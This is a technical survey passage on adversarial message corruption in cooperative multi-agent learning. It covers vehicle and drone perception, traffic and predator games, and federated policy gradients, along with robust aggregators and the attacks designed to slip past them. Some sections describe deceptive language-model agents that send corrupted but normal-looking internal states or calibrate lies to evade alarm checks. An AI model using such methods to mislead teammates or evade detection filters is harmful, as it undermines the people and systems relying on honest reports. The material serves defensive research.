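If the receiver's values are accurate, a small shift can cause only small mistakes. The condition for changing an action also ensures that the new action's true value is at most 2L‖δ‖ below the best. For the car at the junction, a shift of 0.35 metres can't cause a mistake that loses more than 0.35 points. Larger mistakes need a larger shift, or a network that reacts to some messages far more strongly than the real situation warrants.

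When an attack misleads several receivers at once, the team can lose more reward than it would from the same mistakes made separately. For example, if two cars approach a junction and only one wrongly drives on, the mistake is harmless because the other can still brake, but if both drive on, they collide.

### How much error the task tolerates

Suppose nine robots on a road report their positions to a tenth, which has to stop near the middle of the honest ones. The honest positions have a standard deviation of 1 metre, two of the nine robots are corrupted, and the tenth stops at the median of the reported positions. On average it stops 35 cm too far along. The team would usually succeed if stopping within 50 cm counted as a meeting, but would usually fail if the limit were 20 cm.

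For normally distributed positions, the error varies widely around its mean of 35 cm, with a standard deviation of about 28 cm. Even with nine honest robots, the median is typically 23 cm from their average. The table gives the approximate share of failed meetings.

| Tolerance | Nine honest robots | Two of nine corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 3% | 30% |
| 20 cm | 39% | 73% |

The attack therefore makes the tolerant team fail about nine times as often, although the average shift is well within its limit. The strict team loses more meetings in total, but it was already failing often because a median is too imprecise for its task. If the robots meet on open ground and the attacker shifts both coordinates, the average displacement is √2 × 35 cm, or about 49 cm, which nearly reaches the tolerant team's limit.

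Some tasks require agreement more than accuracy. If all ten robots head for the median of the same messages, a shifted median only moves their meeting point slightly. An attacker can cause more harm in these tasks by giving the agents conflicting information. The Misalign attack in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to agents' observations instead of their messages, making small changes that disrupt their shared picture of the environment. In several of the 22 tasks tested, it matched or outperformed attacks that first learn to imitate the team, even though it needs less information.

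### Shared perception in vehicles and drones

The experiments by Tu and colleagues give the clearest measurements of how direction affects harm. The vehicles in these experiments only detect objects; they take no actions and receive no reward. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes share more than 70% of their combined area. The attacker's limit of 0.1 per feature is unrelated to how much the vehicles' features differ.

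Random noise within that limit was harmless, but optimised changes cut average precision from 82.19 to 7.55 with two vehicles and from 89.93 to 52.31 with four. This is consistent with random changes cancelling out and matched ones adding up.

The next table compares ways of combining messages when one vehicle is corrupted. The learned network passes information between vehicles and combines it with a mean, a median or a softened median. The first row replaces the whole network with a plain average. Each cell gives precision without the attack, then with it.

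| Combination | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.09 / 0.90 | 89.25 / 12.93 | 92.43 / 41.77 |
| Learned network, mean | 82.19 / 7.55 | 89.93 / 52.31 | 92.94 / 76.18 |
| Learned network, median | 82.11 / 12.80 | 87.12 / 67.70 | 90.75 / 86.30 |
| Learned network, soft median | 82.19 / 21.53 | 89.67 / 61.37 | 92.49 / 84.99 |

With four vehicles, the median recovers about 15 points of average precision under attack but loses about 3 points when there is no attack, because it discards useful information. On these figures, it gives better average precision than the mean if an attack affects more than about 15% of frames. The soft median loses almost nothing without an attack, but recovers less than the median with four vehicles.

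Even with median aggregation, the attack lowered performance by more than 19 points with four vehicles. The corrupted messages were not extreme enough for a robust aggregator to discard as obvious outliers, and the features that reached the detector still carried part of the adversarial pattern.

In a second test, drones photographed objects on a table from two to seven viewpoints and averaged their features. The attack cut precision to below 1 with two drones and to about 14 with six. In both tests, having more honest senders weakened the attack by diluting the corrupted features.

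Additional attackers undo this benefit, especially if they choose their changes together. The table gives precision for vehicles that use the learned network with a mean.

| Corrupted vehicles | 4 vehicles, separate attackers | 4 vehicles, joint | 6 vehicles, separate attackers | 6 vehicles, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.31 | 52.31 | 76.18 | 76.18 |
| 2 | 39.02 | 28.31 | 64.02 | 54.50 |
| 3 | 24.27 | 12.07 | 51.58 | 35.13 |

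The same share of corrupted vehicles can do different amounts of damage in teams of different sizes. When half of the vehicles are corrupted and the attackers cooperate, precision is 7.55 with two vehicles, 28.31 with four and 35.13 with six. Larger teams also have more honest views of each object.

The drones were also much safer from an attacker without access to the team's network. With two drones, precision was 66.28 without an attack and 66.21 when the attacker used a separately trained copy of the network. Precision fell to 42.59 when the attacker used a copy trained to imitate overheard messages, and to 35.69 with a further refinement.

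The attacker also has little time, since the vehicles record ten frames a second. Tu and colleagues allowed it one small update per frame. Precision with two vehicles fell only to 56.98 when the attacker started afresh each frame, but to 7.55 when it carried its previous change over to the next frame. The attacker would lose this advantage against a team whose situation changes abruptly.

Training the network on attacked messages (adversarial training) almost eliminated the damage. It raised precision under attack from 7.55 to 83.44 with two vehicles. With four vehicles, the outcome depended on the number of attackers in training.

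| Attackers in training | No attacker | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

This is a strong result, but the attacks in training and testing had the same limit of 0.1 per feature. A shift based on the team's spread could exceed that limit in some coordinates, and a network trained this way might not resist it.

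Because of this limit, it is hard to estimate from these figures how much reward a team would lose to an attacker that stays within the honest spread. They do show that a receiver's network can be far more sensitive to small changes than one would expect if the message simply reported a position.

A perception error also does a driver no harm if the object is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks in a vehicle's blind spots are hard to notice but have little impact, and they cite an attack whose errors appear more than 20 metres away. Their own attack therefore targets nearby cars.

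He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, study vehicles that save bandwidth by sending only the regions of their feature maps that seem important for detection. An attacker can exploit this by concentrating its changes where the receiver is uncertain and leaving clear detections mostly intact. The attack keeps the changed features within a fixed distance of the sender's true features and also tries to make them look benign. Several attackers working independently can produce similar features, which then appear to confirm one another.

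Against four attackers, a defence designed by He and colleagues kept average precision at 0.69 out of 1, though they used a looser standard for a correct detection than Tu and colleagues did. Existing defences that relied on a single measure of consistency did much worse. The scenes contain at most seven vehicles, so four attackers are always a majority, and no median or trimmed mean could be expected to withstand that.

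### Attackers that learn from the team's reward

Xue and colleagues measure the loss in games where the team earns a reward. They train a team, pick one agent at random as the attacker, and let it learn by trial and error which changes to its messages reduce the team's return. The attacker's other behaviour stays the same. It can practise against the other agents for many episodes but can't inspect their networks.

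There is no hard limit on how far a false message can be from the true one, but the attacker receives a penalty of 0.001 times the squared distance between them. Changing one coordinate by 10 units therefore adds a penalty of 0.1, while in one of the games the team earns 10 points for each prey it catches. This weak penalty allows large changes, and in a StarCraft example the false messages were quite different from the true ones.

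In the predator-prey game, three predators try to catch six prey on a 7-by-7 grid, and at least two predators must act together to make a catch. The team uses CommNet, which averages messages. Early in training, the attacker's changes to the messages were close to random, and the team's return hardly fell. Once the attacker had learned, the return fell by 40%, or by 33% in a version of the game that penalises failed catches.

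The success rate fell less for cars using the attention-based TarMAC. It dropped from 99.9% to 87.2% on a small map with one junction, and from 94.9% to 88.8% on a larger map with four. The 88.8% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the drop on the larger map is uncertain.

A third team played StarCraft battles with NDQ, a method that keeps messages short, and its win rate also fell sharply. In one of these battles, three exploding units have to attack an enemy together because it takes all three to destroy it. The corrupted unit's messages changed which action another unit ranked highest. One changed decision can lose such a battle, so c in the formula for lost return would be very high.

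Xue and colleagues then trained a two-part filter on messages labelled as true or false. A detector estimates which messages are false, and a second network tries to reconstruct what the sender would honestly have sent. The filter restored most of the predators' return and raised the TarMAC success rates to 96.4% and 93.2%. In the two StarCraft battles, the team again won about 60% and 55% of the time. Replacing either part of the filter with random choices made the defence much worse.

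The filter was less effective once the attacker could adapt. When the researchers froze the filter and retrained the attacker, the predators' return fell by about 30%, or 20% in the version with penalties. They therefore trained a population of attackers and defenders against each other, adding new strategies that did well against the existing ones. The resulting defence mixes several filters, and the table compares its average return with a single filter's against a range of attackers.

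| Team and task | Single filter | Mixed filters |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty for failed catches | 40.74 | 41.75 |
| CommNet, penalty for failed catches | 31.91 | 35.38 |
| TarMAC, small map | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| TarMAC, large map | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| NDQ, three exploding units | 11.32 | 12.36 |
| NDQ, one scout and two fighters | 16.33 | 17.70 |

The mixed defence did better in every task, by up to 11%. In larger StarCraft teams, where two of the four agents were attackers, the attackers learned faster and a single filter took much longer to recover the team's performance. The mixed defence again did slightly better, with returns of 15.86 against 15.50 in one battle and 18.39 against 17.03 in the other.

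These experiments show that false messages alone can greatly reduce a cooperative team's return. They leave open whether messages within the honest spread can do the same, because the attacker could send messages outside that spread and none of the three teams used a robust aggregator to combine messages.

### Which decisions the attacker changes

Standen and colleagues distinguish how many decisions an attack changes from how much damage those changes do. Their attacker alters some of the messages to one agent at a time. An altered message must stay within a total distance of 1 from the true message, a limit that doesn't depend on how much the team's messages differ. The receiver feeds all messages into its network without applying a median or other robust rule.

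In the larger traffic game, up to 20 cars on intersecting routes choose between stopping and going. The team loses 10 points for each collision and a little for every step the cars take. The table gives results for a team that shares raw observations and faces an attacker that acts in about half of the steps.

| How the attacker chooses its moments | Actions changed in attacked steps | Return | Collisions |
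|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | −28.2 | 0.14 |
| High ratio of best to worst action value | 100% | −29.4 | 0.16 |
| High value of the best action | 100% | −58.0 | 2.83 |
| Large gap between best and worst action | 96% | −188.7 | 15.23 |
| Messages with most influence, weighted by cost | 99% | −210.6 | 17.29 |
| Messages with most influence, towards worst action | 99% | −218.4 | 18.03 |

The first attack in the table changed every action it targeted and lowered the team's reward by about one point. Almost all of those changes must have come at moments when stopping and going were equally good. The last attack changed slightly fewer actions but caused more than 100 times as many collisions.

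With only two actions, the decision margin is the gap in value between the best and worst actions. In the smaller traffic game, with one junction and at most five cars, decisions with large margins were harder to change, but changing them lowered the return more. Attacking the quarter of steps with large margins changed only 23% of the actions, yet it lowered the return from −1.33 to −2.78. The attack based on the ratio of values targeted about a quarter of steps and changed the action in all of them, but the return fell only to −1.42.

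The next table gives the team's lowest average return in each game under any of the main attacks, at any tested attack rate. One team shares observations, and the other uses the four fixed messages of a method called RIAL. In the navigation game, three agents look for a landmark. In the two hunting games, three predators pursue six prey, and only the second game allows diagonal moves.

| Game | Observations, no attack | Observations, worst | Four messages, no attack | Four messages, worst |
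|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Hunting | 42.4 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| Hunting with diagonal moves | 35.6 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Small traffic game | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.25 |
| Large traffic game | −28.2 | −261.1 | −25.8 | −32.8 |

Sharing observations gave the attacker much more influence in the hunting and traffic games. The fixed messages offered less protection in navigation, where the return fell to about zero. Some attacks in navigation raised the return. When the attacker acted in a quarter of steps, the return of the team sharing observations rose from 1.56 to about 2. The limit on how much a small shift can reduce the return doesn't apply here, because it assumes accurate values.

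No single way of choosing targets worked best in every scenario. In their published summary, Standen and colleagues report that their methods did the most damage in half of the 30 scenarios, improving on existing attacks in those cases by an average of 42%.

A distance of 1 can be large or small compared with the spread of a team's honest messages, depending on the messages' units. The returns therefore don't show how much reward a team would lose from a shift of, say, 0.35σ. They do suggest that many changes would be harmless and a few would lose the team a lot of reward.

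### Tests with limits taken from honest teammates

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the question by basing the attacker's limit on how honest teammates behave, but both use language models instead of agents trained for a team reward.

In *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), several language-model agents read different pieces of evidence and pass their internal states to a coordinator, which answers a question. These states are long numerical messages, much like learned feature maps. The researchers corrupted one agent but kept the overall magnitude of the altered part of its message at the level of its honest peers. This limit is looser than staying within zσ in every coordinate, but it is still based on the team's own messages.

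Out of 65 questions, the coordinator answered 21 correctly without an attack. The table shows how the direction of the false message changed this.

| Corrupted message, at honest magnitude | Correct answers out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 23 |
| Taken from a neighbouring question | 22 |
| Optimised against the coordinator | 5 |
| Optimised on a neighbouring question | 16 |

A filter that rejected messages of unusual magnitude caught none of these attacks. On 100 questions from another dataset, the optimised attack cut correct answers from 47 to 16. As with the vehicles, an ordinary-looking message did little harm unless the attacker could inspect the receiver and tailor the message to it. The coordinator used no median or trimmed mean to dampen the change. A wrong answer also differs from a lost return because it triggers no further actions.

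*Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) ties the limit directly to honest noise. Four robots measure values between 0 and 100 in the 36 cells of a grid and pool them in a shared map. Honest measurements of a cell differ only by sensor noise, with a standard deviation of 4. The robots can remeasure a cell to check a teammate's report, but this uses up their budget. One robot lies, and it may cause only a limited number of extra alarms.

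If another robot has already measured the cell, the liar can shift its own report by an amount too small to trigger the alarms. This moves the average of the two reports by less than one standard deviation, or under 4 points on the 100-point scale. A false report at the far end of the scale is wrong by about 75 points on average, and the whole error enters the map if nobody checks the cell.

Anand and Pappas calculate that rare, large lies do more damage for the same number of alarms unless teammates check more than about 89% of the liar's reports. Above that level, many small shifts within the noise do more damage. In the experiments with an attack, teammates checked well under 89% of the reports, so rare, large lies were the better strategy. When language models controlled the honest robots, a scripted attacker using this strategy added a total of 20 to 99 points of error to the map, depending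 on how many alarms it risked. The experiments measured map error, not reward.

The result depends on the robots' measurements overlapping so little. A median or trimmed mean can reject a large lie only if several teammates report on the same thing, and most cells in this map have one or two reports. If all teammates observed the same object, large lies would stand out, and an attacker would have more reason to stay within the honest spread. If the honest reports also differed as little as these sensors' readings do, the resulting shift would be small and would change only close decisions.

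## Damage when messages carry what agents are learning

An error in a message sent during training stays in the receiver's parameters. The receiver computes its next message from those parameters, so even a tiny error can grow if the attacker repeats it.

### How a small shift builds up

Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, study teams like Lee and Panagou's, whose agents have private rewards and share their parameters with their neighbours. Each agent learns an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function, as well as a model of the team's average reward. A round of training the critic has three steps:

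1. Agent i compares its critic's estimate with what just happened. If $r_i$ is its reward, s the old state, s′ the new one and $v_i$ the critic's parameters, the estimation error is $e_i = r_i + \gamma V(s';v_i) - V(s;v_i)$.
2. It takes a small step of size α to reduce this error, $\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\, e_i \nabla V(s;v_i)$, and sends $\tilde v_i$ to its neighbours.
3. It replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own $\tilde v_i$ and its neighbours'.

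The reward model learns in the same way. The actor then makes its last action more likely if the outcome was better than expected according to the two estimates, and less likely if it was worse. With plain averaging in step 3, one self-interested agent can lead all the others to maximise its own reward instead of the team's.

A robust aggregator in step 3 limits the attacker to a very small shift in each round. If the agents start a round with the same parameters, their messages differ only by α times the difference in their estimation errors, so the honest spread is proportional to α. But the shift recurs in every round. For example, in a task with one state, a discount factor of 0.9, a step size of 0.01 and private rewards with a standard deviation of 1 point, an attacker might keep the aggregate 0.3 standard deviations too high. That is about what one corrupted sender among five achieves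 on average against a median of normally distributed values. The shift adds 0.003 points to the critic's estimate each round. Honest updates pull the estimate back more strongly as it rises, and the two effects balance when the error reaches 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 points, a thousand times the shift in a single round. A smaller step size slows the growth of the error but leaves its final size the same.

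To do harm, the attacker has to raise the estimates for some states or actions relative to the rest. An equal error in every state would do no harm, because the actor's learning depends only on which outcomes are better than others.

### Why the receiver needs to remember who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a large class of aggregators can't remove such a bias. Their theorem concerns distributed learning, where honest workers send noisy estimates of one gradient. It covers every rule whose output is unaffected by shuffling the senders' names independently in each round. Memoryless rules have this property, as do rules that store all past messages without recording who sent them. The class includes the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan.

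Let ℓ(x) be the loss at parameters x, with its minimum at x*. Let μ be the curvature of the loss, σ² the variance of honest gradients and δ the corrupted share of the n workers. For any such rule there is a problem on which the expected error after t rounds is at least of the order

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x_t)]-\ell(x^*) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

provided that δn ≥ 4(1 + log t). More rounds don't reduce this error.

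If an attacker adds a constant bias b to the aggregated gradient, learning stops where the true gradient cancels the bias. Near the minimum the true gradient is μ(x − x*), so learning stops at a distance of b/μ from the minimum, where the excess loss is b²/(2μ). When the corrupted share δ is small, no aggregation rule can guarantee a bias below about √δ σ for every distribution of honest values. Substituting this for b gives the form of the bound, δσ²/μ up to a constant. A flatter loss has a smaller μ, so the same bias moves the learner further from the minimum.

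The proof compares two problems. In the noisy problem, every worker is honest. Each reports μx − σ/√p with probability p = δ/6 and the gradient μx otherwise. The rare reports shift the average, so the minimum lies at σ√p/μ. In the noiseless problem, honest workers always report μx and the minimum is at 0, but the corrupted workers send the rare value as often as it would occur in the noisy problem. With probability at least one half, there are enough of them to do this in every round. The server then receives the same numbers in both problems, so a rule that ignores workers' identities gives the same answer to both, and at least one answer is wrong.

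Recording which worker sent each value makes it possible to tell the two problems apart. Suppose 40 of 200 workers may be corrupted, so that each honest worker in the noisy problem sends the rare value once in 30 rounds. After 300 rounds of the noisy problem, every worker has sent it about ten times. In the noiseless problem, 40 workers have sent it about 50 times each and the other 160 have never sent it.

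The theorem is limited evidence about hidden shifts, because the rare value in this example is about 5.5σ from the usual one and a filter that looks for outliers would drop it. Dropping it is correct in the noiseless problem, but in the noisy problem it discards honest information, and the learner misses the minimum even when nobody is attacking. With normally distributed noise, the bias an attacker can cause in a median is roughly proportional to δ, and the final error is closer to δ²σ²/μ. The proof also needs a large team, with at least 32 corrupted workers for 1,000 rounds.

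### How momentum exposes a repeated shift

Honest noise changes from round to round, while a useful attack keeps pushing the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore have each worker send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}.$$

This averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. Independent noise largely cancels, but a constant shift stays the same size. The table shows the effect of a shift of 0.3σ in the original units after many rounds of averaging.

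| β | Spread of honest messages | The 0.3σ shift, in units of that spread | Shift equal to 0.3 of that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 0.3 | 0.30σ |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 1.3 | 0.07σ |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 4.2 | 0.02σ |

An attacker who knows about the momentum will send a smaller shift, as in the last column, so momentum helps more by limiting the size of the shift than by catching the attacker. The server doesn't need to keep its own record, because each honest worker's message already contains that worker's history.

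Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum works with any aggregator whose squared error is at most proportional to δ times the honest variance. After T rounds, the average squared gradient is then of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)},$$

which falls to zero as training goes on. With 25 workers, 5 of them corrupted, the term in brackets is six times as large as without corruption, so training needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same bound, ignoring constants. The constants may be large. For centred clipping, the aggregator they propose, the proof gives a factor of 4,000 and allows at most 10% of workers to be corrupted.

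Their experimental results are more encouraging than these constants. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of which used the A Little Is Enough attack. Without momentum, every robust aggregator lost a lot of accuracy. Momentum improved results for most aggregators and attacks. Higher momentum made training more stable, and centred clipping came very close to matching training without an attack.

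This defence works only if the same workers stay corrupted throughout. If the attacker can corrupt a different set in each round, a sender's history carries no information and the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker can't change names. Registration wouldn't stop an attacker on the communication channels who alters different agents' messages at different times.

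### Agents that learn copies of the same task

Federated reinforcement learning is the closest counterpart to this setting. Each agent practises in its own copy of an environment, and the agents train one shared policy by sending policy gradients, which estimate how to change the policy's parameters to raise the return. Each agent computes its gradient from its own batch of episodes, so honest agents' gradients differ, though larger batches make them more alike.

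Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, allow the corrupted agents to change in every round, so remembering past messages is no use to them. They reduce the noise at its source instead. In their version with a trusted server, the agents occasionally sample a large batch of N episodes each, and the server combines their gradients with a robust aggregator. In the other rounds, the server samples a small batch itself and uses it to update the previous estimate. With K agents, a corrupted share δ and J for the expected return, the expected squared gradient of J at the end is at most

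$$\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi_0]}{\eta T} + \frac{C\sigma^2}{N}\left(\delta+\frac1K\right),$$

where η is the step size, C a constant, and $\Phi_0$ depends on how far the starting policy is from the best one. The first term vanishes with more rounds. The second is the damage that the attacker and the remaining noise can do, and only more episodes per batch or a smaller corrupted share will lower it much once there are many agents.

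Without a server, a corrupted agent can send different gradients to different teammates, making their parameters drift apart. Jordan and colleagues add an agreement procedure after each update, where each exchange of messages at least halves the largest gap between the parameters of most honest agents. The method works if fewer than a quarter of the agents are corrupted. For a fixed share of corrupted agents, the number of episodes each agent needs grows with the desired accuracy as fast as it does for a single agent using a basic policy gradient method, so the guarantee shows no clear gain from working together.

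In tests by Jordan and colleagues, a team using the method learned faster than an agent training alone, even with 3 of its 13 agents corrupted. It did nearly as well as an unattacked team that averaged its gradients. The tests used two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The corrupted agents acted at random, sent large random vectors, or chose gradients that brought the average of all 13 close to zero. The researchers did not limit any of these attacks to the spread of honest messages. In the third attack, each corrupted agent has to send about 3.3 times the average honest gradient, in the opposite direction, to cancel the ten honest ones.

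An earlier method, FedPG-BR, from *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2021), filters the gradients more selectively. The server takes their median and averages only those that resemble it in both direction and length. The server then combines this average with a gradient from its own episodes to reduce noise.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that gets past this filter. Their Normalized attack tries to turn the aggregate away from its original direction instead of moving it as far as possible. If u is the aggregate without the attack and û the aggregate with it, the attacker maximises

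$$\left\lVert \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}-\frac{\hat u}{\lVert \hat u\rVert}\right\rVert = 2\sin\frac{\theta}{2},$$

where θ is the angle between them. It first chooses a direction, starting from the honest aggregate scaled to length 1 and adding a multiple of a fixed vector that opposes the sign of the average gradient in each coordinate. It raises or lowers the multiple as long as the angle grows. Then it adjusts the length of the vector in the same way. The attacker tries each candidate on its own copy of the aggregator, so it needs to know the rule but doesn't have to measure σ. What the filter accepts sets the limit.

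Fang, Wang and Gong tested six aggregators on the cart and spacecraft tasks and on an inverted pendulum. The Normalized attack was the only one of five that broke FedPG-BR, which withstood the earlier attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. That earlier attack sets its limit using the distances between honest vectors. The tests did not include A Little Is Enough, so they don't show how a fixed shift of zσ would affect a policy gradient.

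Their defence splits the agents into fixed groups, trains a separate policy in each group and lets the policies vote on every action. A corrupted agent can spoil only its own group's vote. If 10 of 15 policies choose to push the cart left and 5 choose right, two corrupted agents can narrow the result to 8 against 7, but it takes three to reverse it. For continuous actions, the team takes the geometric median of the groups' choices. With each of the robust aggregators as a base rule, the reward under attack stayed close to what plain averaging achieved without an attack. The drawback is that every policy learns from fewer agents.

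### When honest agents really disagree

Momentum and larger batches reduce the spread of honest agents' messages only if that spread comes from noise. In the teams that Figura and colleagues study, agents also send different parameters because their private rewards differ, and those differences persist no matter how long an agent averages.

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that exact learning is impossible when a corrupted agent can behave just like an honest one. The proof covers policy evaluation, a simpler task in which the agents keep their policies fixed and only learn the team's value function. Suppose each of ten agents, numbered 1 to 10, gets a reward equal to its number in every state. The honest agents' average reward is 6 if agent 1 is corrupted and 5 if agent 10 is. With a discount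 factor of 0.9, the correct values are 60 and 50. But the corrupted agent can follow the rules exactly in both cases, so agents 2 to 9 see the same messages and must reach the same answer. A record of past messages doesn't help, because it would be identical in both cases, including the senders' names.

They also show that if up to f agents may be corrupted, no algorithm can guarantee that the rewards of more than |H| − f of the |H| honest agents influence what the team learns. In a team of ten with two corrupted, the rewards of two of the eight honest agents may therefore have no influence.

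In a team with private rewards, trimmed means reach only the weaker goal of keeping the parameters bounded and bringing them to a neighbourhood of the attack-free solution. Figura and colleagues argue that this can still leave a large error, because an attacker can steer each parameter separately within the range that trimming accepts. Their example has three honest agents, one corrupted agent, and two equally likely states, 0 and 1. Honest agent i gets a reward of i − 4s in state s. The agents model the average reward as $\lambda_1+\lambda_2 s$, for which the correct parameters are 2 and −4. The corrupted agent always sends 5 and −10, and the agents drop the highest and lowest value of each parameter.

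In simulation, the estimate for state 0 rose above every honest agent's reward because trimming left the two parameters following different pairs of agents. The 5 is the highest first parameter, so trimming removes it along with agent 1's value, and $\lambda_1$ follows the rewards of agents 2 and 3. The −10 is the lowest second parameter, so $\lambda_2$ follows the rewards of agents 1 and 2. This second parameter changes only in state 1 and stops changing when the estimate there is −2.5. Visits to state 1 still push $\lambda_1$ up at that point, so it settles at 3.5, where visits to state 0 pull it down equally.

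| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rewards | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 |
| Their average | 2 | −2 |
| Estimate with trimmed parameters | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Estimate with trimmed estimation errors | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The corrupted values in this example lie outside the honest range, but values inside it could have the same effect. If the attacker copied agent 3's first parameter and agent 1's second in every round, the trimmed means would be the same. Each number would match an honest one and lie at most about 1.2 standard deviations from the honest average. No honest agent would send the two numbers together, but trimming each parameter separately doesn't detect this.

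The last row of the table shows the idea behind the remedy that Figura and colleagues propose. They make the receiver reduce each neighbour's message to a single number before it trims. The method relies on all agents using the same features φ(s) to describe a state, with the critic's estimate equal to $\phi(s)^\top v$. An honest update then moves the parameters only along φ(s), by an amount that depends on the sender's estimation error. The receiver works back to that error:

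$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{\phi(s)^\top(\tilde v_j - v_i)}{\alpha\lVert\phi(s)\rVert^2}.$$

This is exact if the two agents had the same parameters before the update. The receiver then drops up to H of the largest values above its own error and up to H of the smallest values below it, where H is the maximum number of corrupted agents it allows for. It averages the rest and takes one step of that size along φ(s). A corrupted agent can send a vector of any length, but it influences the receiver only through one number per round. It can still bias that number, so the estimates in the last row, calculated with a plain trimmed mean of the errors, are each off by 0.5.

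Figura and colleagues prove that the critic, the reward model and the policy each converge to a neighbourhood of an attack-free solution. The proof assumes that the corrupted agents' behaviour eventually settles and that the network is well connected, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If all honest agents get the same reward, the neighbourhood shrinks to a point, and corrupted messages can't change what the critic and the reward model finally learn.

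They tested a neural-network version with five agents that cross a 6-by-6 grid to assigned positions without colliding. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 20 steps. In separate runs, one agent ignored the others' messages, sent constant parameters, or sent a critic trained on the negative of its teammates' rewards. Without trimming, the team did badly in all three cases. With H = 1, the team learned near-optimal policies, and trimming barely reduced performance when every agent was honest. This version projects only the network's last layer and applies an ordinary trimmed mean to the other layers' parameters, so an attacker could still steer those parameters one by one, though none of the three attackers tried this.

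Hairi and colleagues compared several aggregators on a team of ten agents, two of them corrupted. The agents moved at random in a task that rewards them for covering landmarks and penalises collisions, and they learned the value of this behaviour from 40 features. Their algorithm combines an f-trimmed mean with the usual critic update. They prove that honest agents end up with the same parameters when there is a single feature, but the value they agree on may keep changing.

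The corrupted agents either sent random vectors or used one of two attacks from 2019, aimed at Krum and the trimmed mean respectively. Hairi and colleagues measured the squared Bellman error, which is the squared difference between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They also measured how far apart the honest agents' parameters were.

| Aggregator | Squared Bellman error | Agreement among honest agents |
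|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean (their algorithm) | close to unattacked averaging, even under the attack on trimmed means | best overall, together with the error |
| Krum | large under all three attacks | good |
| FLTrust | 0.801 with random vectors, low under the attack on Krum | poor under the attack on Krum |

FLTrust accepts only messages that point in roughly the same direction as the receiver's own parameters. Krum's result is more worrying for a team because the agents agreed on bad estimates, so they could not have detected the problem from their level of disagreement. However, the study measures errors in a value function that the agents never used to choose actions.

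Lee and Panagou measured the reward of ten agents trained to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered one or two messages at a time on links to a single agent. The attacker added a positive offset to every set of parameters, proportional to their average size and capped at 1. Teams using either the trimmed mean or the projection method of Figura and colleagues ended with visibly lower rewards than an unattacked team, even though the network met the connectivity condition. Teams using a method that compares copies of a message relayed by different neighbours kept the full reward.

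Lee and Panagou attribute the loss both to corrupted parameters within the accepted range and to trimming itself. Different agents discard different neighbours, so some agents' rewards count for more than others'. Their attacker scaled its offset to the size of the parameters, not to σ. Late in training, honest messages may differ by little more than one small learning step, so many of these offsets probably lay outside the honest spread. Values outside the spread move a trimmed mean at least as far as values within it, so a shift that stayed within the spread would probably have harmed this team less.

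## When a receiver can tell shifted messages from honest ones

Honest messages differ from one another, and each sender's messages usually fall on both sides of the average over time. Corrupted messages can break these patterns while staying within the normal range. For example, if three of nine robots report the same position to the centimetre at every step, each report may look ordinary, but honest robots would hardly ever agree so closely. A receiver that rejects only messages far from the others will miss this agreement.

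### Too alike and too close to the centre

The shifted message of Baruch and colleagues gets past Krum because it is close to the honest average, but when messages are long, a receiver can also use that closeness to detect it. Suppose honest messages have d independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with standard deviation σ. An honest message then lies about σ√d from the honest average, while a message shifted by zσ in every coordinate lies only zσ√d away. The table gives typical distances for 1,000 coordinates and z = 0.3.

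| Distance between | Formula, in σ | Value, in σ |
|---|---|---|
| An honest message and the honest average | √d | 31.6 |
| A shifted message and the honest average | z√d | 9.5 |
| Two honest messages | √(2d) | 44.7 |
| A shifted message and an honest one | √((1 + z²)d) | 33.0 |
| Two shifted messages | 0 | 0 |

The distance of honest messages from the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ, so the shifted message is about 31 standard deviations too close. A filter with both a lower and an upper limit on distance would reject it.

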